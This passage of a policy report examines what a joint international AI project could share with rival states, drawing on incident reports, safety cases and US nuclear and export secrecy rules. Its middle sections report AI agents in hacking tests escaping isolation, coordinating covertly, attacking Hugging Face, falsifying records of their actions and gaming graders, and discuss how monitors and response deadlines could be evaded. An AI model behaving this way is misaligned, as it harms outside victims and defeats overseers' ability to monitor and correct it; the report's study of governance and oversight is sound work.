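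Partner states might want to do some of the safety research together as well as receive its results. Bucknall and colleagues compared four areas of technical AI safety work in which rivals might cooperate. For each area, they asked whether cooperation could advance AI capabilities in general, help the rival catch up or pull ahead, expose secrets about other strategic technologies, or give the rival a chance to do damage. They judged joint work on verification and protocols less risky than joint work on infrastructure and evaluations.

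Verification means checking claims, such as a state's statement about how much computation it used for a training run. A method for confirming that figure probably doesn't help anyone build a better model. The states can also limit the checks to facts that all sides already know. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, which lets members fly over each other's territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. They also warn that mathematical proofs about a model might uncover properties its developers didn't know about, and that inspectors in a data centre could learn about its security systems. A partner might also hide a weakness in the verification software to fake compliance later. Developing the software in the open, with large rewards for anyone who finds a flaw, would make that harder.

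Protocols are written procedures and standards, such as a common definition of an AI incident. Writing them mostly means codifying what all parties already know, so little can leak, and nobody needs access to a partner's AI systems. The main worry is political, because governments and companies have used international standards to favour their own industries.

Shared infrastructure, such as computing clusters and research software, is riskier because people can use it for almost anything. A cluster built for safety experiments could also train dangerous systems, and a partner could tamper with it. Bucknall and colleagues think the danger is smaller because a great deal of AI infrastructure already exists, so a little more may not matter much, and because partners that share a system have a better chance of noticing what a rival does with it. Bucknall and colleagues also see little risk of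 exposing secrets through general testing software such as Inspect, which AISI has made public.

Joint work on evaluations worried the researchers for several reasons. The partners might have to share elicitation techniques, which a rival could apply to its own models. A numerical test for a dangerous skill would also let a state that wanted the skill measure its progress. Tests of hacking ability may require secret knowledge, and joint testing can mean giving a rival's staff privileged access to the models. Tests for false or biased statements raise fewer of these problems, so the researchers suggest that rivals focus on subjects like these.

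These are reasoned judgements, not measurements, and Bucknall and colleagues don't advise rivals to avoid the two riskier areas altogether. They may also have underestimated one risk. They thought evaluations unlikely to advance AI directly, because a test measures ability without improving it, and the only indirect effect they discussed was that developers might try to raise their scores. But if a developer can train directly on an automatically graded test, as the *RLVE* experiment suggests, then rivals who build such tests for hacking together would also be giving each other a way to train models to hack.

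Most of the dangers they found in evaluations come from designing and running tests together. A governor can receive a score, its uncertainty and the test conditions without doing either. The partners could therefore do the protocol work together, agreeing on the limits and on what every test report must contain, and leave the project's own testers to build and run the tasks.

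## When do incident reports and risk assessments give capability away?

Testers choose in advance what an evaluation will measure and how much to report. But after an accident, staff have to decide what to tell the board while they are still finding out what happened, and a full explanation may include parts of the training recipe.

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. It ran many copies of the models as agents, each working on its own task, and meant to isolate them from the internet and one another. About 1,200 of them left each other messages through a shared software service. Agents also got onto the internet, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets.

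### The five parts of an incident report

| Part | In the Hugging Face case | What a board would use it for | Who else could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | About 700 agents attacked another company between 11 and 13 July | Judging whether staff control their models | A rival learns that such models exist |
| Harm | Agents ran code on 41 production server workers and copied four private code repositories | Deciding on a pause, an apology or compensation | Hardly anyone |
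| Cause | Impossible tasks, very persistent models, and training that had rewarded forbidden shortcuts | Judging whether it will happen again | A rival developer |
| Method | A chain of software flaws and leaked passwords | Asking whether other organisations are exposed | Human attackers, and anyone training a model to hack |
| Fix | No direct internet access, stronger isolation, closer monitoring | Deciding whether tests may resume | Attackers learn what they would have to get past |

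Facts that embarrass managers are often the safest to share. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity from an ExploitGym run on 27 June, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, responders found that someone had gained administrator rights over the shared service. Testing resumed two days later. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on 20 July, a week after it ended and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. A governor can use these dates to ask why nobody stopped the tests, without helping a rival's engineers build anything.

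The method matters most to whoever can repair the flaws. OpenAI reported one flaw to the software's maker on 6 July and later worked with the maker to check the repairs. Governors only need to know whether their own countries' agencies use the same software and have updated it.

Some details of the fix are useful to an attacker too. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitors notice something worrying, and expects them to pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30. An attacker could infer that he may have up to an hour before the activity is paused. The board could vote on these deadlines, but publishing them more widely could help attackers.

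### What OpenAI and the outside investigators published

OpenAI published its report on 26 August. METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research published a separate study of the agents' behaviour the same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI set the scope and could remove any non-public information from their text.

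| Subject | OpenAI | Wijk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | April to July | Almost entirely 7 to 13 July |
| How OpenAI trained the research model | To persist and to cooperate with other agents, among other abilities | Partly removed by OpenAI |
| What the agents wrote | One short message from May and an invented example | Thirty raw excerpts, with others paraphrased |
| The agents' instructions | Left out | Summarised |
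| Missed warnings and planned repairs | Described at length | Outside the agreed scope |

Hugging Face had already published more about the attack method than OpenAI did. Hugging Face's account of 29 July included lines of code, while OpenAI's contained none (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). A joint project would face the same problem, since it can decide what its own governors read but not what a victim publishes.

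OpenAI had good reason to withhold the full transcripts. Many were millions of tokens long, and if they averaged three million, the set held about 3.9 billion tokens. That is close to the 4 billion that can be enough to distill DeepSeek's R1, though some of the text is program output. Governors would learn little from the transcripts, because even the investigators had to leave most of the reading to AI agents, which made mistakes. The investigators also used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits.

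The limit of thirty raw excerpts is harder to defend. The investigators' private report had over 100, most of them probably short, and nobody could train a model on 70 more excerpts. A rival might learn something from the style of the reasoning, but thirty excerpts already show that style. Paraphrasing the others lost little of use to a governor, who needs to know what an agent intended, not its exact words.

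OpenAI also removed the end of one agent's name to protect its intellectual property, and the investigators replaced it with "[big]". Greenblatt (2026), in a shorter post with the same title, mentions that this agent had the same task as another but a larger budget, so the missing characters may have been the size of its budget. The number is still secret, but a reader can guess what kind of number OpenAI wanted to hide.

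#### Explaining the cause

The cause of the incident is the hardest part to share with a rival. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. Agents with impossible tasks and large budgets kept looking for ways round them. Their training had encouraged this, because some training tasks were also broken, and agents that got past the restrictions were sometimes rewarded. OpenAI published a chart showing that such behaviour became more common over "some part of training", but didn't say which part.

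A governor needs to know that OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to cooperate in order to understand the incident. But a rival also learns from this which skills a leading developer is working on and that the training succeeded. This probably helps the rival only a little, because OpenAI had already described failures of a model trained for long tasks in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), and the rival would still have to work out how to do the training.

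METR wants investigators to go further and ask whether specific reinforcement learning runs caused the misbehaviour and whether the planned remedies would work, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. An investigator needs to see much of the training recipe to answer those questions, but a board could make do with the conclusions, for example that broken tasks had rewarded break-outs, that staff had fixed the tasks, and that the break-out rate had since fallen by a stated amount.

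The board would still need someone to check the conclusion, because the two reports explain the attack differently. OpenAI wrote that the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had already worked out how to produce valid answers, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents thought the scorer might reject answers obtained by cheating, although OpenAI had not switched on such a check. Keeping answer keys offline would help if the agents were looking for solutions, but it would do little if they were trying to fool the scorer. In that case, removing impossible tasks would matter more.

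### Warning a rival government

An incident can also affect another country before any board has met. If the agents had broken into a Chinese hospital instead, the Chinese government might have mistaken it for an American attack.

On 20 September US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States had proposed a system for notifying China of AI incidents that could threaten national security. He did not explain how it would work, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. By 10 November he was saying that a direct channel had been agreed. Neither statement shows that a government has used the channel to send a notice.

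Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told the newspaper that the system would need named contacts, agreed classes of incident and emergency procedures. Its purpose would be to clarify facts and intentions early, when the danger of miscalculation is greatest. A first notice needs to cover only what happened, whether it is still going on, and whether any government ordered it, so the sender can leave out the cause and the method. The recipient would learn that the sender's country has a model capable of the attack, but a victim would soon find that out anyway.

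Delay is a bigger problem than secrecy. A government can't report what a company hasn't noticed, and OpenAI took a week to realise that its agents were responsible. Manoj Harjani of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore pointed out that the plan lacked private-sector involvement, and doubted whether the two sides would use the system effectively. In 1999, after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts.

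Both the United States and China have incidents to report. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* lists Google's Gemini and Kimi K3, from China's Moonshot AI, among models that had recently acted outside the limits of their tests. Since either country could be the next to send a notice, both have a reason to keep the required contents short.

### Safety cases

An incident report describes a past failure, whereas a safety case argues in advance that a failure is unlikely. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the use of safety cases to safety-critical industries. In its 2024 sketches of safety cases, Anthropic expected a complete one to include detailed experimental designs and possibly run to hundreds of pages.

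In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed using safety cases earlier, with structured safety documentation required before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. The paper treats full safety cases as a goal and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI had introduced them by 18 November, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Using them earlier matters for secrecy because someone arguing that a training run is safe has to describe the training, while someone arguing that a finished model is safe to release can rely mostly on tests of that model.

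*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese account by 卜, explains that the guidelines cover three technical areas: containment, monitoring and alignment training. Containment, meaning the barriers around the model, and monitoring involve little that would help a rival train one. The argument about alignment training, which is supposed to make the model inclined to behave well, describes part of the training method.

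Governors can examine the first two areas through a few numbers. Suppose agents escape their sandbox in 1 test run out of 100, and the monitors miss 1 escape in 20. If the failures are independent, an escape goes unnoticed in 1 run out of 2,000. If the method agents use to escape also deceives the monitors, this could happen in up to 1 run out of 100. The board should therefore ask whether the safeguards can fail together, and it can do so without seeing how either works.

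The public answer to that question is unclear in the Hugging Face case. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, in which agents had falsified the record of some action. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. Both may be right if the monitors use a different record or the two teams counted different things, but a governor would need to know which explanation is correct.

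OpenAI's guidelines also require another member of the team to write a dissent that looks for flaws in the safety case, and the team running the training has to reply. The dissent may be the most useful document for a governor, but it also gives an attacker a list of weak points. The staff could give the board the dissenter's risk estimate and the team's reply immediately, and hold back the technical description of each flaw until they have fixed it.

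#### When the assurance is part of the recipe

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and software monitors check it for signs of cheating or deception. This works only while the reasoning stays candid. If training rewards reasoning that looks harmless, the model may learn to write such reasoning and misbehave anyway.

OpenAI's policy is that the automated graders that score a model's work during reinforcement learning should not see its reasoning. A board deciding whether to rely on the monitors would want this assurance. The July incident gives it some support, since agents that went to great lengths to falsify the record of their actions seemed unconcerned about anyone reading their reasoning. Wijk and colleagues suggest OpenAI's training policy as the reason but aren't sure. OpenAI claims that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before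 the agents broke into Hugging Face.

The same assurance also describes part of the training recipe. A rival learns from it that the developer uses automated graders, rewards actions and results, and gets strong models without scoring the reasoning itself. In 2024 that might have saved a competitor some experiments. By late 2026 it helps little, because DeepSeek's published recipe for R1 has already shown that this works. Whether an assurance is safe to share therefore depends on when it is shared as well as what it contains.

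Correcting a false assurance tends to reveal more than the assurance itself did. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses OpenAI's admission that some graders had seen the reasoning (the chain of thought, or CoT) while training recent models. The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis, which found no clear damage to monitoring. But to judge whether such a mistake did harm, a reviewer needs to know how much of the training it affected and what the graders were rewarding. The assurance that "the graders see no reasoning" is enough for a board as long as it's true, but if it turns out to be false, somebody the board trusts has to look at the training.

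### Figures that reveal research speed

Risk staff often measure how fast a model is improving, and a rival can use the same figures to judge how fast the project's research is going. In December OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show that their safeguards are adequate before a model crosses each limit. OpenAI wants to base the limits on perplexity and other tests, and according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), it also published the trend in its own models' perplexity.

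Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is on average as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing between eight equally likely ones. Suppose a rival knows from its own experiments that getting from 8 to 7 takes ten times the computation. If the project reports the same improvement and its bills show only three times the computation, the remaining factor of about 3.3 must come from better methods or data.

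Comparisons between companies are less exact than this. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes that perplexity figures are hard to compare across laboratories and don't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't check OpenAI's figures, because they come from its internal code. But partners in a joint project would probably insist on a standard test to enforce the limit, and that test would also make the rival's calculation more accurate.

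Other safety statements from 2026 contain similar clues:

| What the developer disclosed | Why a board would want it | What a rival can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's growing share of Anthropic's AI research and development work | AI may be taking over its own development | Anthropic's research may be about to speed up |
| Anthropic delayed pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks | It shows that the company is holding back | Roughly how much later the next models will arrive |
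| OpenAI hopes to reuse the base model of the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | The fault may lie in later training | OpenAI considers the base model good enough to build on |
| Much of OpenAI's work on Astra was still paused in August | It shows whether the new safeguards are ready | How much time there is to catch up |

InfoCom also reported Anthropic's delay. The Wall Street Journal reported the plan to reuse the base model, in an article that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. OpenAI announced the pause in its Astra work in an update on its safeguards.

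Like the size of the project's lead, these four facts would help a rival government decide how hard to race, but they wouldn't help an engineer build a model. The board could receive dates in quarters instead of weeks, and perplexity as "far below", "near" or "over" the limit. The staff should also look for clues in unexpected places. OpenAI's incident report mentions in passing that another internal model came from the same family as Astra but had different post-training, so a competitor learned that OpenAI was developing several models from one family.

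### Safety methods that improve the model

Some safety methods make a model more useful, so explaining them to a rival gives away capability. Bucknall's team calls this a capability externality and gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which researchers used to make models do what people asked. In 2022 OpenAI reported that human raters preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion weights, trained this way, to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Sharing the method with a rival before publication would have given away as much as the theft that the RAND researchers imagined.

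Repairing faulty training tasks is a newer example. OpenAI's September guidelines call for using agents to find and fix reinforcement learning tasks that a model can pass by cheating. Suppose a model works honestly in half its attempts at such a task and succeeds in 10% of them, and cheats in the other half and succeeds in 90%. Honest work earns a reward in 5% of all attempts and cheating in 45%, so nine out of ten rewards reinforce cheating. After the repair, every reward reinforces the skill the developers wanted to teach. The model should become more honest and better at its work, though OpenAI hasn't published a measurement of how much better.

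Sharing such a method would give a rival stronger models, but withholding it would probably leave the rival's models cheating more, which could endanger other countries too. To oversee the project, the governors need to know only what share of tasks was faulty before and after the repairs, so they don't need the tool that finds the faults. Those figures wouldn't make the rival's own models safer, though.

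#### Sharing a lock without the weapon

The United States faced a similar choice in the early 1960s, after it had developed permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. It shared the basic designs with the Soviet Union because an unauthorised Soviet explosion could have started a war that neither side wanted. According to Bucknall and colleagues, this was possible because both governments saw the benefit and because early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons.

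Containment is the closest equivalent in AI. A rival could copy OpenAI's rule that frontier training should have no live internet access, or its use of two separate layers of network isolation, without learning anything about how OpenAI trains its models. Deadlines for answering alerts and the power to stop a run are just as easy to separate from training methods. Sharing these measures in outline would help a rival's engineers test their models more safely, and the project could keep the exact configuration to itself.

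Reinforcement learning from human feedback and repairs to training tasks are different because they change what the model learns. More safety work is moving in this direction. OpenAI plans to include more examples of safe behaviour in pretraining, and a full explanation of that measure would have to describe part of the data mixture.

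## How do existing secrecy rules separate how to build a thing from what it does?

The American officials who shared lock designs with the Soviet Union had to separate facts about the lock from facts about the bomb. US law has several sets of rules for sorting knowledge this way, and the most detailed concern nuclear weapons. Nobody wrote these rules for AI, and they mostly assume that anyone allowed to read a secret is on the same side as its owner.

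### Classification guides

President Barack Obama's Executive Order 13526, *Classified National Security Information* (2009), governs most American state secrets outside the nuclear field. It was still in force in August 2026, when the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which supervises the classification system, issued *Appeal Procedures for the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel* (2026) under it.

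An official may classify information under the order only if the US government owns, produces or controls it, it falls into one of eight categories, and the official can identify or describe the damage its release could reasonably be expected to do to national security. One category covers scientific and technological matters, and another covers the capabilities and vulnerabilities of systems, so both a training recipe and a model's score on a hacking test could qualify.

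Only the president, the vice president, agency heads and officials with a written delegation may be the first to decide whether a fact is secret. Everyone else applies their decisions, which are listed in a classification guide. An engineer who drafts a test report looks up each fact in the guide and marks each paragraph as secret or open.

The implementing rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Classified National Security Information* (2010), was also current in mid-2026. It requires every classification guide to identify its subject, the official responsible for the decisions, a contact for questions and the date of issue or last review. For each secret item, the guide must give a precise description, the level of secrecy, the reason, the date or event that ends the secrecy, and any special handling instructions. A guide has to list open items only "when useful".

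A joint project could adopt most of this, but its guide should always list the open items as well as the secret ones, so that governors know they can demand test scores, for example. If the guide lists only secrets, staff have to judge whether everything else is open.

It's harder to say who would sign the guide. In the American system, the signatory must be responsible for the programme or be the agency's senior secrecy official, and must have the power to classify at the highest level in the guide. A joint project has no such person until its treaty creates one. If an American official signed, Washington would decide what its partners could read. If the whole board signed, the rival's governor would have to read the guide first, and a precise guide can reveal what it protects. For example, the entry "the use of method X in pretraining" reveals method X. For nuclear secrets, the Code of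 Federal Regulations' *Management of Restricted Data (RD), Formerly Restricted Data (FRD)* addresses this problem by limiting who may read the guides, even unclassified ones.

A private company's training recipe isn't a state secret under the order, because the government neither owns nor controls it. If the project hired that company, as Forethought proposes, a similar ownership condition would cover the work it did for the project but might not cover methods it already had. The treaty would have to settle whether it does before the company started work.

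Under one drafting rule, when only a small part of a document is secret, its author should put that part in a separate addendum whenever practicable, so that the rest can circulate. This would suit board papers well. A report on a release could give all governors the score, the margin and the number of attempts, and put the elicitation prompts in an addendum for the project's own testers.

#### Ten years is a long time in AI

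An official who classifies something first looks for a date or event within ten years that would end the need for secrecy. If there isn't one, the information normally stays secret for ten years, and usually for no more than 25. Key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction can stay secret for up to 75 years. Agencies must review their classification guides at least every five years.

These periods are far too long for most AI knowledge. If methods become three times as efficient each year, they improve 243-fold in five years (3^5) and about 59,000-fold in ten (3^10). Few people would want a ten-year-old recipe, and for most of the decade the guide would have barred governors from seeing outdated facts. It works better to end secrecy when a specified event occurs, such as an open-weight model reaching the same score.

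Appeals are slow too. Anyone with authorised access may challenge a classification, and agencies may not punish people who do so in good faith. The agency has 60 days to reply. If it doesn't answer within 120 days, the challenger can go to the appeals panel. Agencies must update their guides to reflect the panel's rulings. When somebody asks an agency to declassify a document and gets no decision for a year, the panel may send the case back, and the agency then gets another year. A governor who wants to see a withheld test result before a vote would need an answer within days.

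Under the order, officials must also leave information open if there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy, and choose the lower level if they doubt which level applies. This hasn't prevented overclassification. On 5 October 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary of war, complained in a memo that outdated procedures lead to incorrect classifications and trap vital data, according to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*. The Air Force had admitted in August that its manual process contributes to high error rates and frequent overclassification. A joint project's staff would have the same reasons to be cautious as Air Force officials, and would also have a rival on the board, so a similar rule in the project's guide would probably achieve little unless somebody enforced it.

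### The nuclear rule

The Atomic Energy Act sets up a separate secrecy system for nuclear information, implemented by part 1045 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The Act's main category, Restricted Data, covers the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, the production of the special materials in them, and the use of those materials to produce energy. New information on these subjects counts as secret until the Department of Energy's classification director decides otherwise, whereas information under the general order is open until an official classifies it.

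The director then applies the test in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Determining if Information is RD, FRD, or TFNI* (current in August 2026). The information may stay secret only if its unauthorised release must reasonably be expected to cause "undue risk to the common defense and security".

An earlier version of the test was stricter. In the 2013 edition of the rules, the Department of Energy's *Classification and declassification presumptions* allowed officials to classify information only if they could identify and describe the risk. The present test omits this requirement, but the definitions of the secrecy levels keep a weaker form of it. Even the lowest level, Confidential, requires a risk that the official can "identify or describe". Since all Restricted Data has a level, officials still need a specific danger in mind, though naming it may now be enough.

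Officials also may not classify new information if there is significant doubt about the need. The 2013 text explicitly required them to declassify already classified information in such cases, while the current text mentions only new decisions. The older version would be better for a board, because most disputes would concern information the staff had already decided to withhold.

The director has to consider seven questions, some of which are very close to the uplift test. One is whether the information would significantly help an adversary develop or improve nuclear weapons. Another is whether it's already so widely known that classifying it would make the system look foolish. The 2013 rules gave an even clearer example of Top Secret information, which was a detailed description of critical design features that would let a country build a weapon or substantially improve one.

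The closest equivalent to the decision test is a question about the public benefit of publication, including how important the information is to public discussion. It concerns citizens in general, who debate nuclear policy but don't approve individual weapons. The American system deals separately with people who need a secret for their work, by giving cleared staff access on a "need to know" basis. This works because a cleared reader is supposed to be trustworthy. A rival's governor would need to know a great deal but would also be one of the people the secrecy is meant to keep out, so a joint project has to consider the need for access and the risk of disclosure together.

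#### What officials presume secret and open

The director doesn't start from scratch each time, because the rule lists areas that officials should presume secret or open. Some of them form pairs:

| Presumed secret | Presumed open |
|---|---|
| Detailed designs and functional descriptions of nuclear explosives | General effects of nuclear weapons |
| Details of critical steps in making nuclear materials | General descriptions of how the processes work |
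| Weaknesses that would allow sabotage or unauthorised use | The fact that a weapon has safety features, such as fire-resistant parts |
| Yields and deployments of specific weapons | The time and place of a nuclear test, and a range for its yield |
| Behaviour of materials in a nuclear explosion, if useful mainly for weapon design | Properties of uranium and plutonium at ordinary temperature and pressure |
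| Features of military reactors that civilian ones don't share | Civilian power reactors, except uranium enrichment |

These are only starting points, and the director may depart from them for a new fact.

In each pair, the open item lets an outsider discuss the weapon, while the secret one would help somebody build, attack or defeat it. The entry on safety features is a good model for AI. The public may know that a weapon contains explosives that are hard to set off by accident, but not how to get round that protection. A project could treat its containment measures the same way. The rule would not suit a safety feature whose existence alone reveals how a model is trained. For example, disclosing that automated graders never see a model's reasoning would give away part of the training recipe.

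The rule's yield ranges, such as "less than 20 kilotons" and "20-150 kilotons", are useful too. In a 1974 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, so the second range shows that a test respected the limit without revealing its exact yield. A board could receive evaluation scores in ranges whose edges match its own limits. But ranges hide trends. If successive models scored 4%, 7% and 12%, each score would appear as "below 20%", and the board would have no warning that the next model might exceed the limit.

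The list also shows where the nuclear comparison fails. Officials presume that mathematics, engineering and other basic sciences are open, and the executive order bars them from classifying basic research that isn't clearly related to national security. This openness does little harm in the nuclear field, since a physics student would still need enriched uranium or plutonium to build a weapon. But a better AI architecture or optimiser is itself mathematics and engineering, and a rival with enough chips can use it straight away. If a joint project copied this presumption, it would leave many of its most valuable algorithmic insights open.

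AI also lacks the boundary between civilian and military knowledge that the nuclear rule draws. Uranium enrichment is the exception in that rule, because the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material. This overlap caused trouble for a joint project in the 1970s, when A. Q. Khan, who worked for a Dutch contractor to the centrifuge programme run by Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany, took designs home to Pakistan, where they became the basis of its enrichment programme. Pretraining resembles enrichment because the same recipe can produce a model that tutors children and one that breaks into networks.

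#### Bans on hiding mistakes

The nuclear rule forbids officials to classify anything in order to:

- conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error;
- prevent embarrassment to a person, organisation or agency;
- restrain competition;
- hold back information that needs no protection;
- restrict circulation by choosing an improper level;
- hold back information that bears solely on the environment or on public or worker health and safety.

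The executive order has the first four, but not the last two.

The first two bans would suit a joint project with little change. They would have applied, for example, to the warnings that OpenAI's staff missed before the July attack on Hugging Face. They would be hard to enforce, though, because they concern an official's purpose, and a manager who wants to hide a mistake can usually find a technical reason for secrecy. A ban on using secrecy to restrain competition would need rewording. It makes sense for a government that shouldn't favour one supplier, but a joint project withholds its recipe from a rival member to stop that member from competing with it.

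The ban on withholding safety information covers only information that bears "solely" on safety. In nuclear work, plenty of safety information is separate from weapon design. Officials presume that the types of waste from weapons production are open, as is the mere presence of a material at a particular site. Neighbours of a plant can thus learn what might be in their water without learning how the plant uses the material. AI safety information is more often mixed. The dates in OpenAI's incident report bear only on safety, but the finding that training had rewarded forbidden shortcuts concerns both safety and the training recipe. Under the nuclear wording, managers could withhold that finding. A project would need a stronger rule requiring staff to separate the safety part of a mixed fact and give it to the board.

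The Department of Energy used to publish an annual report, and a justification whenever it departed from its presumptions. It dropped both in its *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), noting that it had received only one request for the annual report since 1997. Partner states would probably read such a report more carefully, since each would want to know how often the staff had withheld information the guide presumed open.

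#### What staff may say after a leak

A leak doesn't end secrecy under either system. Under the nuclear rules, people with access must not confirm or correct anything in the press that may be Restricted Data, because a comment can do more damage than the leak by showing that the information is accurate. The Department of Energy may consider declassifying the information if the leak is credible enough.

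This rule makes sense for a project's dealings with the press, but its board would need a clear answer from the staff if a newspaper reported that the project had trained a model to deceive its testers. The staff could confirm or deny the misbehaviour and, to protect how the model was trained, refuse to comment on any training method in the article. They would have to refuse whether or not the article described the method correctly, since refusing only when it was right would confirm it.

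### Knowledge for the people who use the weapon

Generals need to know what a bomb does and how to use it, but most don't need to know how it works. US nuclear secrecy rules have a separate category for information about use, misleadingly called Formerly Restricted Data. The information is still secret, but the Departments of Energy and Defense have jointly decided that it relates mainly to the military use of nuclear weapons and that ordinary secrecy measures can protect it. Typical examples are the numbers, locations and yields of weapons.

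The two departments must also agree before declassifying such information, and they can move it back to Restricted Data if the reason for the transfer no longer applies. A joint project could use the same arrangement, with its developers and safety staff deciding together that, say, scores and incident summaries belong in a category for governors. Neither group could change the category alone, so the developers could not reclassify an embarrassing result by themselves.

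But the category works for bombs because an officer who knows a warhead's yield and has practised using it is little closer to being able to build one. With AI, a rival's officials could use their access to a model to distill it, by training their own model on its answers. A similar category for people governing AI could therefore include test scores and lists of abilities, but not large collections of prompts and answers.

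### What allies could learn

The closest precedent for a board with foreign members is section 144 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which regulates what the United States may tell other countries about nuclear weapons.

An earlier law, passed in 1951, let the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the American programme, share secret data on refining uranium, developing reactors and producing fissionable material, but not on designing and fabricating weapons. The commissioners had to agree unanimously that sharing would substantially promote American security. Producing the material had taken up most of the cost of the Manhattan Project, so the law protected the bomb's design but allowed cooperation on the most expensive part of building one. A joint AI project would make a similar mistake if it guarded its architecture but gave every member as many frontier chips as it wanted.

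Section 144(b) of the 1954 Act, as Congress first passed it, newly allowed the Defense Department to give an ally or a regional defence organisation such as NATO the secret data it needed to develop defence plans, train personnel, and assess what enemies could do with nuclear weapons. The ally had to be making a substantial contribution to the common defence. Design data remained off limits, except for a weapon's external characteristics (such as size, weight and shape), its yield and effects, and the systems for delivering it. These could be shared only if the Commission and the Defense Department both judged that they wouldn't reveal important information about the design or fabrication of the nuclear parts.

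This is very close to applying the decision test and then the uplift test. The ally received data for a stated purpose, and officials then checked whether the data gave away the design. Section 144 also covered what could be inferred from the data. A warhead's weight and yield are fairly harmless separately, but someone with both can infer how efficient the design is, just as someone with a project's bills and effective compute can infer the quality of its methods. A joint project could copy this structure almost unchanged by listing the decisions its governors have to make, giving them the data those decisions need, and having two separate offices check each package for clues to how the AI is built.

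The arrangement lasted only four years in this form. According to the notes to the US Code on CustomsMobile, a site that reprints American trade and customs law, the 1958 amendment removed the ban on revealing important information about the design of the nuclear components. It allowed the sharing of design information and of data needed to develop compatible delivery systems. An ally that only makes plans can manage with a warhead's dimensions and yield, but one that builds aircraft and missiles to carry the warhead needs to know more. The limits on what a project's board sees could loosen in the same way. If partner states moved from voting on a model to building government services or weapons around it, they would ask, with good reason, for more than summaries.

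The amendment also opened a second route, for countries that had already made substantial progress with their own nuclear weapons. Congress' *Public Law 85-479* (1958) set this condition both for transferring nuclear material for weapons and for exchanging weapon design data. Britain, which had first tested a bomb in 1952, signed an agreement with the United States the day after the law took effect.

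This makes sense if the concern is uplift, because a country that already has the bomb gains less from the secrets of another country's bomb, and helping it doesn't create a new nuclear power. The same reasoning works badly for a joint AI project with rivals. The partner with the strongest AI programme would qualify for the most secrets because it already knows most of them, but it is also the partner best able to use the rest to gain a lead. Congress could accept the risk of sharing bomb secrets because the other country was a close ally that contributed to a common defence. Section 144 is therefore a good model for sharing with partners that have no AI programme of their own, but only its 1954 version is much use for sharing with a rival.

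### Export controls and the word "required"

Secrecy laws mainly cover what governments know. Export controls also apply to private companies, so their rules have long had to separate the knowledge that makes a product dangerous from the rest of what its maker knows. The US Export Administration Regulations do this with the word "required". Technology counts as "required" for a controlled product only if it is "peculiarly responsible" for reaching the performance level at which controls begin.

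In the regulations' example, a product becomes controlled at 400 megahertz. Methods A, B and C let a manufacturer reach at most 399 megahertz, so none of them is required. If adding D and E brings the product to 400 megahertz, only D and E are controlled. Like the uplift test, this compares what a manufacturer can do with and without a method. Public research and ordinary engineering practice are not controlled, even though the finished product depends on them.

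AI has no such clean boundary, because a rival can often replace a good method with more computation. Suppose the board controls models that complete more than half of a set of hacking tasks, and a developer needs 10^26 operations to reach this level with method D and 10^27 without it. D is required for a rival limited to 10^26 operations but only convenient for one that can run 10^27. A document describing D could therefore be controlled for one partner and not for another, and its status would change when a partner bought more chips.

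Export law also treats knowledge about using a product more leniently than knowledge about building it. A company allowed to export a controlled item can usually also send the minimum technology a buyer needs to install, operate, maintain and repair it. For a model that partners reach through the project's own computers, that minimum is an account and a manual with no information about training.

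Under US export law, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. A partner state's engineer at the project's American data centre could therefore need an export licence to read a document on a colleague's screen. Unless the treaty or a special exemption dealt with this, American officials could restrict what the other owners' staff learned from a project their governments had paid for.

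#### The Bucy report

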